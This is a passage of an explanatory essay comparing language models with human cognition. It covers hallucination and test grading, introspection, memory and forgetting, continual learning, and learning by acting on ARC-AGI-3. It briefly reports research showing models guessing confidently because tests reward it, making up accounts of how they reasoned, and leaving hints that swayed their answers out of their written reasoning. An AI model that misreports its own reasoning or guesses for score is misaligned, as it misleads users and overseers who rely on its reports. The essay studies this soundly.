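Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. A classic statistical estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, takes the share of items seen once as the probability that the next item will be one not seen before. So about 20 percent of the statements in fresh text of the same kind should give birthdays that the training text never mentioned. A predictor that matches such text has to produce statements like these about as often, but it can only guess the dates, and a guess is right one time in 365. The expected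 share of false statements is about

$$0.20 \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 0.199$$

The example shows the idea, but the formal theorem subtracts correction terms that are negligible only for much larger collections. The theorem also uses "calibrated" to describe the probabilities a model gives to whole statements, not the confidence it reports.

The theorem leaves room for language models that don't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed list of facts and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would predict text less well, because people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. The training objective itself therefore works against this ability, which counts against the text-only claim more directly than most test failures do. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and a search engine could supply the missing birthday.

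Kalai and colleagues argue that grading is why post-training hasn't solved the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of success raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake loses 3 points. At 60 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent, it is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so the model should answer.

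OpenAI, where Kalai works, published an example with the paper. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini would rank first on accuracy, although it gave about three times as many wrong answers as right ones. The newer model's results also show that developers can reduce the problem. However, penalties for wrong answers help only if the model can identify its doubtful answers, and the small GPT-5 was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

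### Can models report their own internal states?

A model's account of its own thinking, like its reports of feelings, may come from its training text and not from observing itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

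To test for real introspection, researchers need to know what a model's internal state is before they ask about it. In an experiment published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept such as "bread" produces in a model, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the injection strength and layer that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. It reported none in 100 control trials without an injection.

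The model said it noticed something before it had written any word that could reveal the concept. This is more important than the model naming the concept, since adding the pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Lindsey also checked that injections didn't simply make the model answer "yes" to everything, by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no.

In another of his experiments, he put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident and apologised. If he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, it more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal states to judge what it meant, even though the reasons it gave were made up.

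Other researchers use a stricter standard, which requires a model to know more about itself than an outside observer could. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8 percent of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage for knowledge of language. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better, and each model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched those assigned by a very similar model.

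Models also often fail to mention what influenced them. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

People are also bad at explaining their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was the most popular, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they hadn't made, sometimes by praising earrings that only the rejected woman was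 wearing.

People report more reliably on the steps they consciously go through. When someone thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 17 in her head, her errors and pauses usually fit the steps she reports. Claude's account of carrying the 1 didn't fit the steps the researchers had traced.

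## Memory and learning after training

To report how she multiplied 24 by 17, a person has to remember her steps for at least a few seconds. If practice makes her faster by next year, she has retained something else, which she may not be able to describe. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, partly because brain damage can destroy one and spare another. Which of these kinds does a language model have, given that its weights normally stay fixed while people use it?

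### Four kinds of memory

Working memory holds what someone is thinking about now, such as a phone number she is about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including when and where they happened. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what words mean. Procedural memory is memory of how to do things, such as ride a bicycle.

Much of the evidence for these distinctions comes from Henry Molaison (H.M.). In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain. H.M. had far fewer seizures, but in the 55 years he lived after the operation he formed hardly any new memories of events. His working memory was intact, and he could follow a conversation and get a joke. He also kept his general knowledge, and his scores on tests of vocabulary and information didn't change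 significantly over 48 years. But he learned almost none of the words that entered the dictionary after his operation. This suggests that he needed the missing tissue to acquire semantic knowledge quickly, but not to keep it.

H.M. could still learn skills. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had practised tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors on each of three days, though he didn't remember the earlier sessions. In a later study he retained the skill for almost a year.

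Other patients show the opposite pattern. K.F., whom psychologists studied around 1970, could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues asked people to forecast the weather from cards whose meaning they had to learn through practice. Patients with amnesia improved but remembered little about the sessions, while patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the sessions but hardly improved.

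H.M. was a less clear case of hippocampal damage than textbooks suggest. After his death, researchers found that about half of his hippocampal tissue had survived and that his frontal lobe was also damaged. But *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders* describes another patient, R.B., who had similar but milder memory problems after losing only one type of cell in one part of the hippocampus.

Each kind of memory has a rough counterpart in a language model.

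| Human memory | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context window | Holds whole books, where people hold three or four items |
| Episodic | Saved notes and conversations, with a search program | Something has to decide what to save and when to search |
| Semantic | Weights | Normally fixed after training |
| Procedural | Weights | Practice during use doesn't improve them |

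### Is a deployed model like a person with amnesia?

People often compare a deployed language model to a patient with amnesia, such as H.M. Both know a great deal that they learned before a certain date and can follow the present conversation, but neither will remember it tomorrow without notes. The comparison explains how GPT-5, a very capable system, could score 0 percent for memory storage on one proposed measure of general intelligence.

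The comparison is too generous to the model in one respect, because H.M. kept learning slowly. Five years after the operation he moved to a new house, and after eight years and thousands of walks through its rooms, he could draw an accurate floor plan from memory. He also learned a little about people who became famous after 1953. When researchers showed him photographs and gave him initials or the first syllables of a name, he named 18 of 36 people, though he couldn't explain why they were famous. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn even this much, however many times users tell it the same thing.

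In other respects a model is less impaired than H.M., who lost track of new information within minutes if something distracted him. A model can consult everything in its context window, and it can read a thousand words of notes almost instantly at the start of each session.

### Why new learning erases old learning

Developers could let a model keep learning while people use it. Predicting the next token in each new conversation would provide a training signal, so text prediction doesn't require fixed weights. One reason developers keep the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network had already learned.

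A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it estimates whether an animal can fly (1 for yes, 0 for no) from whether it is a bird and whether it is small:

$$\text{output} = w_{\text{bird}}\,x_{\text{bird}} + w_{\text{small}}\,x_{\text{small}}$$

Both weights start at 0. The first task is about robins, which are small birds, so both inputs are 1, and the output should be 1. Training divides the correction equally between the weights, so each becomes 0.5. The second task is about penguins, which are birds but not small, so only the bird input is 1. The output should be 0, so training lowers $w_{\text{bird}}$ from 0.5 to 0. The network now gives the correct output for penguins, but its output for robins has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though the second task included no robins.

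With weights of 0 and 1, the network would get both animals right. It approaches these weights if the two tasks alternate. After another robin, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and after another penguin they are 0 and 0.75. Each further round halves the remaining error.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the problem can be. They trained a network on a task in which people learn word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

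### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the brain avoids this problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, in a pattern of activity that involves few neurons and overlaps little with other patterns. The neocortex learns slowly, its connections changing a little each time the hippocampus reinstates a stored experience during recall, rest or sleep. Because these replays alternate with other experiences, the cortex can learn new things without losing what it has already learned.

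They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they taught it only that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent even plants, the same way. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning much slower but did very little damage to what the network had already learned.

Giving every fact its own weights would also prevent interference, but a network can generalise only because facts share weights. McClelland and colleagues taught their network only which categories a sparrow belongs to, mixing this with the old facts. The network could then also infer what a sparrow can do, because it represented sparrows much like robins and canaries. Without shared weights, it would have had to learn each of the sparrow's abilities separately.

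The theory explains why damage to the hippocampus erases recent memories more than old ones. In two experiments, rats that lost hippocampal tissue within a day of an experience behaved as if the experience had never happened, while rats that lost the tissue later remembered much more. If memories only faded with time, the older ones should have been weaker. Other researchers have since recorded replay directly, and *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes it as patterns in the rat hippocampus that repeat at high speed while the animal rests or sleeps. The paper also cites evidence that the hippocampus does some abstraction itself, so the division of labour is less strict than the original theory suggests.

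H.M.'s old memories fit the theory less well. He knew facts about his childhood, but when an interviewer asked about his mother, he couldn't describe a single event involving her. According to a rival theory, detailed memories of events depend on the hippocampus however old they are.

A system with only the slow learner should be good at finding general patterns in large, well-mixed collections of examples but bad at learning a single new fact quickly. Forcing it to do so should damage what it has already learned. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* makes this point about a network that recognises speech. Teaching the trained network one new word would overwrite other words that share its connections, whereas people can learn some aspects of a new word rapidly.

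Pretraining fits this description fairly well, since it makes many small changes to the weights using shuffled text, although large models memorise some passages quickly. A language model also has a kind of fast learning, because it can use a new word as soon as someone defines it in the context window. But it has no replay to transfer the word from the context window into the weights.

### Knowing a fact in one direction

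Storing knowledge in weights causes problems besides forgetting. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time when given the parent.

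In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat this as one case of a wider limitation. The term comes from experiments of the 1920s to 1940s in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water they passed, but ran straight to the right place when they were later hungry or thirsty. They had learned where the food and water were before that information was of any use to them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning.

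In their example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in its context window. The model has therefore learned both the fact and how to reverse such a fact, but it usually can't combine the two when the sentence isn't in context.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch to control what the training text contained. In one experiment, the text stated 20,000 relations between invented entities and the reverse of all but 200 of them. In another, it contained many codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. Some entries appeared only in a codebook's definition and never in a coded message. The networks could recite these definitions and apply them when given them in the context window. When the definition was not in the context window, the networks'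 accuracy on the unused entries was close to zero, as it was on the 200 missing reversals.

The researchers then gave the networks a substitute for episodic memory by putting a relevant training document into the context window along with a few irrelevant ones. With this help, the networks did very well on both tests. They improved less on a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, and still did much worse on objects that had never been a goal in training.

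Lampinen's team chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiments show what a network could achieve with perfect retrieval rather than with a real search program. Their results also depend on how much associations help the network. A network that hasn't read that eagles have wings can often guess it from having read that many other birds do. Berglund's team had earlier found that models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents, though usually with low accuracy. Developers can also add reversed sentences to the training text, but they have to guess which questions people will ask.

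### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, which can't cause catastrophic forgetting because the weights don't change. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a single planted sentence more than 99 percent of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, but finding one sentence is much easier than combining many. A million tokens is only about 750,000 English words, which a child who hears 11 million words a year would hear in 25 days. A standard transformer also compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

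Retrieval stores text outside the model and brings back only what seems relevant. A typical system turns each stored passage into a list of numbers $d$ and the user's request into another list $q$, then picks the passages with the highest similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The stored text can be documents, old conversations or notes the model wrote for itself. Adding new notes leaves the old ones intact but makes them harder to find. The answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is easy to find because the sentence containing it also names Aristotle. But suppose a user mentions in March that her son is allergic to peanuts, and in June asks for a satay recipe for the family. Her request doesn't mention the son or the allergy, so a search for similar passages may miss the note about the allergy. People forget such things too, but a parent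 is likely to think of the allergy without searching for it.

### Changing the weights without erasing them

Other remedies let the weights change but try to limit how much the model forgets. Developers can imitate replay by mixing old training text with the new. This works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of old text to rehearse grows as the model learns more. They instead changed only a tiny share of the weights.

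Their model had 1.3 billion weights in its basic form. They replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few dozen at a time in each of four parallel lookups. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. To find slots specific to a new fact, the researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

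$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \ln \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 2 percent of the new text's lookups and appears in nine batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.09. A slot that appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0, however often the new text uses it. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment).

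The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with many paraphrases of each. They then measured how much its score had dropped on a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | What training changes | Loss of earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | All weights | 89% |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the original weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | The 500 most specific slots per step | 11% |

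The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the others. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. All three methods did about equally well on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting. The choice of slots mattered, since training every slot that the new text used caused much more forgetting.

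*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models. These models also learned quickly and forgot little, while fully finetuned models learned little and became much worse at school mathematics problems. A different way of scoring the memory slots preserved old knowledge better when the new material gave only a weak signal, but how much learning a model had to give up to retain old knowledge depended on the task.

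These are good results for facts. But Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by reducing overlap, and in the 1995 theory generalisation depends on overlap. They mostly tested the model on the facts it had studied, so the results don't show whether it could reverse those facts or draw conclusions from them.

A more ambitious approach is to design networks that keep learning as they read. In Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described at the end of 2024, part of the model is a small memory network $M$ whose weights change with every token:

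$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t\,S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from each token, and the memory network learns to return the value when given the key. The larger its error, the more the network changes, so unexpected tokens change it more than expected ones. The term with $\eta_t$ carries some of that change over to the following tokens, $\theta_t$ sets the size of the step, and $\alpha_t$ controls how much old content fades. Behrouz's team reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens and found planted facts more accurately than the models they compared it with. Those tests measure memory within one long text, not over months of use.

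*Nested Learning* (2025) generalises the idea by treating a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another. It replaces the division between short-term and long-term memory with a range of memories that update at different rates, which resembles the theory of a fast and a slow learner but with more than two speeds. The researchers used this principle to build HOPE, a model that also learns how to change its own update rule. They describe its results on continual learning and on absorbing new knowledge as promising.

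### Can notes replace learning?

If external memory is enough, the extended claim doesn't need any of these new architectures. Notes can hold most of the facts people remember at work, such as that a client prefers phone calls or that a program crashes unless the database starts first. They can also hold some skills. A model that has worked out how to read a supplier's invoices can save a program that does it and reuse it next year. Users can check, correct and delete notes, which is very hard to do with weights. Lampinen's experiments also show that a fact in the context window can be more useful than the same fact in the weights.

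The opposing argument starts with skills that nobody can write down. H.M. got better at tracing the star without remembering that he had practised, and written instructions would have been a poor substitute for the practice. A radiologist learns to recognise a hairline fracture by looking at thousands of images, and a colleague could not skip that training by reading her notes. A model can learn from worked examples in its context window, but it has to read them again each time, and thousands may not fit.

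Storing experiences as notes also makes it harder to discover connections between them. In the 1995 simulations, the network learned to group birds and fish together as animals only because many separate facts gradually changed the same weights. Notes keep experiences separate, so someone or something has to think of reading a note about a patient's rash together with one about a drug recall written months later. A model could regularly reread its notes and write down general conclusions, which would be a kind of replay. But it could find only the connections that its current weights allow it to recognize, and keep only those it can put into words.

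How much notes help a model also depends on what it learned to do in training. When Lampinen's team removed the training examples that showed a fact and its reverse together, the networks got only about 12 percent of the missing reversals right, even with the relevant document in context. On the codebooks, accuracy was about 6 percent after a similar change. Large language models have had far more training in using their context, so they should do much better with familiar kinds of material. A new kind of work might still require further training.

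External memory is probably enough for facts and for procedures that someone can state, but there is little evidence that it is enough for every skill. Developers can already partly make up for this by training the next version of a model on records of how people used the last one. The hippocampus trains the cortex in a similar way, but without the months-long gaps between model releases.

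## Learning from little experience and by acting

Language models need a great deal of training data, while people can often learn from very little. A child who has seen one giraffe will probably recognise the next. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. One that gets 90 percent of answers right after 100 examples is 100 times as sample-efficient as one that needs 10,000. People also produce much of their own data by trying things out, which a network can't do while it learns to predict existing text.

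### What counts as data

If we count only words, people are far more efficient, since a child would need about 10,300 years to hear GPT-3's training text. But children also see, hear and touch things, and Yann LeCun argues that sight alone makes up the difference. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the total is

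$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A training collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, comes to half of that.

This calculation probably makes children look less efficient than they are. Much visual input hardly changes from one moment to the next, and blind children learn to talk without any. Nobody knows how to convert visual input into an equivalent number of words, so any single ratio between a child's data and a model's is partly arbitrary.

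The comparison also depends on what each learner has already learned. An adult who picks up a new card game already knows what cards, turns and winning are, and a pretrained model's training has also covered these concepts. A system could therefore learn a new task quickly even if it learns very inefficiently from scratch.

### Does pretraining play the part of evolution?

Defenders of language models often say that we should compare pretraining with evolution rather than with childhood. A newborn inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a new network starts with random weights. They conclude that we should compare a person's learning with what a model learns after pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pretraining "crappy evolution".

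The size of the genome is one reason to doubt this. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 900 times as much space. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify their strengths one by one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck, and argues that the genome must instead encode compact rules for wiring a brain. Those rules have no room for the vocabulary and encyclopedic knowledge that a model gets from pretraining. The ability to read also can't have evolved, because writing is only about 5,000 years old.

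But the genome's size limits only how much evolution could pass on, not how many lives it took to find it. Compact rules can also be very useful. A program that builds and trains a transformer takes up a few kilobytes without the weights, so the genome's 750 megabytes are ample for a good learning method and some expectations about objects and people. The analogy between pretraining and evolution therefore explains part of the gap between a newborn and an untrained network, but it doesn't justify treating all of pretraining as evolution, because most of what a model learns from text is knowledge that people acquire during their lives.

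For the extended claim, it matters less how a system got its starting knowledge than whether it can then learn new tasks quickly.

### One character and a few minutes of play

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another person's drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5 percent of the time, and two neural networks were wrong 8.0 and 13.5 percent of the time. A program the researchers designed for the task was wrong 3.3 percent of the time. It treated a character as a series of pen strokes, and had learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually draw them. It could also draw new examples of a character, and judges could tell these from people's drawings only 52 percent of the time.

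By 2017, a neural network had reduced the error to 1.5 percent. Lake and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers had worked mostly on recognition and neglected other things people can do after seeing a character once, such as drawing it or inventing a similar one.

Video games test learning by acting. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a network trained by reinforcement learning, learned dozens of Atari games but needed 200 million frames of each game, about 38 days of continuous play. People learn such games in minutes. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites Pedro Tsividis and colleagues' 2017 finding that people learn orders of magnitude faster than such reinforcement-learning networks, even when both end up playing equally well.

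People learn quickly partly because they already know so much. Tsividis's team also had some people read the manual for Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. According to *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this raised their average first-round score from 356 to 1,848. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed a game's graphics so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. People who could finish the original in about two minutes needed more than 20 for the altered version.

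Machines have since become much more efficient learners. Tsividis and colleagues' *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes a program that learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as people. It worked out rules such as "touching this object destroys it" and used them to plan, but its designers had given it the objects as symbols, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. In the same year, EfficientZero learned Atari games from images, with two hours of play per game. Its median score was 109 percent of that of a professional tester who had also practised for about two hours, though it did badly on some games. Slow learning was therefore a weakness of particular methods and not of machines in general, although neither system was a language model.

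### How children experiment

In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. In a later version, block A sets off the machine by itself, block B doesn't, and the two blocks together set it off twice. Three- and four-year-olds mostly say that only A is a blicket, although B was on the machine two of the three times it lit up. Children who have to stop the music when both blocks are on the machine tend to take off A.

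Children can also learn what kind of rule to expect, which psychologists call an overhypothesis. In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed four-year-olds and adults a machine that needed two blickets at once. They then brought out new blocks. Blocks D and E did nothing alone, but D and F together set off the machine. If the machine still needs two blickets, D and F are both blickets, but if one is enough, only F is. The children counted D as a blicket more often than the adults did. Most adults kept assuming that one was enough, despite what they had just seen.

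In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children experimented freely with a virtual machine and three blocks, some of which were "blickets" that could make the machine light up. There are 11 possibilities, because any of the seven non-empty sets of blocks could be the blickets if one blicket is enough, and four sets are possible if the machine needs more than one. Putting all three blocks on together reveals nothing, since the machine lights up in every case. Testing each block alone identifies the blickets if one is enough. If no block works alone, the machine needs a combination, and testing at most three pairs identifies the blickets. The researchers compared the children's choices with those of programs that experiment optimally.

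*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) reports that many leading learning algorithms, tested on the same virtual machine, had trouble generalising from one kind of rule to another. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models did better, reliably recognising machines that needed one blicket, but failed on those that needed two. The models share this bias with the adults and not the children, perhaps because they learned from what adults write. Listing the possible rules and eliminating them one at a time reduced the bias, so at least part of the problem was in how the models searched.

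### Gopnik's cultural technologies

Gopnik argues that we should think of language models as a cultural technology, like writing, printing and libraries, rather than as minds. Such technologies let people use what others have discovered, whereas children who experiment find out what is true from the world itself.

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the difference in 2023. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with drawing, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose objects like the teapot about 85 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so about three-quarters of the time. Older models did much worse. The gap between children and GPT-4 is modest for a claim about two different kinds of system, and the models tested are now three years old. Gopnik still holds this position. *What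 Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child to explain what she thinks AI still can't do.

Gopnik's library comparison fits a base model better than a model that acts. A model with tools can run an experiment when its sources conflict, which a library can't do. Scientists also both pass on culture and make discoveries, so doing one doesn't rule out the other. Critics can add that language models have solved open problems in mathematics. Gopnik could reply that a proof needs no new observations, so the better test is whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it.

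### Sutton's argument from goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In an interview in September 2025, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the world.
2. Predicting the next token isn't a goal of this kind, because the prediction doesn't affect what comes next in the training text.
3. A text predictor learns what a person would say, not what would happen if it did something.
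4. Without a goal, no action is better than another, so the system gets no feedback from which to learn while people use it.
5. So language models are the wrong starting point, and intelligent machines will have to learn continually from the results of their own actions.

Premise 2 is true of pretraining. Premise 3 is too strong, because texts also record what happened when people did things. But the model can't choose what those people tried.

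Reinforcement learning in post-training changes more. DeepSeek's model received rewards that depended on its own attempts to solve problems, which gave it something like a goal. Developers also train models to use computers, where the model has to respond to the results of its commands, such as an error message or a changed file. Such training provides much of what Sutton asks for, though developers choose the tasks and the learning normally stops before release. Sutton objects that solving mathematics problems means working out the consequences of assumptions, which is very different from learning how an unknown world behaves.

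This kind of training is also inefficient, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025. If a model succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, finding out whether one attempt succeeded provides

$$-0.25 \log_2 0.25 - 0.75 \log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

of information, even if the attempt took 5,000 tokens. In pretraining, a single token to which the model gave a probability of 0.2 provides 2.3 bits. So reinforcement learning gives a model goals but doesn't make its training more like a child's in its use of data. Any human-like efficiency would have to appear afterwards, when the trained model meets something new.

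### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test for this built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest in grid puzzles. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic expectations about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. To rule out success by luck, the developers checked that a million random moves didn't solve any level after the first. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 kept back for testing.

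The score measures how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the median number for people who completed the level the first time they played the game. Unfinished levels score 0. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1, and a cap stops efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

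A low score can mean slow success as well as failure. A model that completes all six levels of a game but needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. One that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as people, scores 6/21, or 29 percent. People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48 percent.

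*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models all scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* has the July scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the September scores. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
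|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models tested | Below 1% | No figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No figure |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With its provider's context management, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many per level. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people did, although ARC Prize had expected models to still need far more exploration than people after learning to solve the games.

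Astra also wrote down the rules it had inferred in a compact notation and used them to plan, which Sutton's argument suggests a text predictor wouldn't do. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs to simulate one maze game, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Within a game, it learned from the results of its actions, although its weights stayed the same.

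### What the gap between the two scores means

OpenAI had investigated the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness kept the model's past moves and short notes but deleted its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

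The standard harness that ARC Prize used for Astra likewise preserves only the notes that the model chooses to write. This is a little like making H.M. rely on his own notes after every move, whereas the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's context management even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than its best score on the standard harness. So most of the gap seems to come from difficulty in keeping track of a long game rather than in working out its rules.

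ARC Prize nevertheless defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats all providers alike and that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the original puzzles, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects software built for this test. In an early experiment that shows why, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness made by hand for one game and scored 97.1 percent on that game but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

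The higher figure is more relevant to the extended claim, which allows external memory, but the lower one is a fairer comparison between models. Neither figure supports the text-only claim. The foundation reported in March that the latest base models still did poorly even on its first set of puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining.

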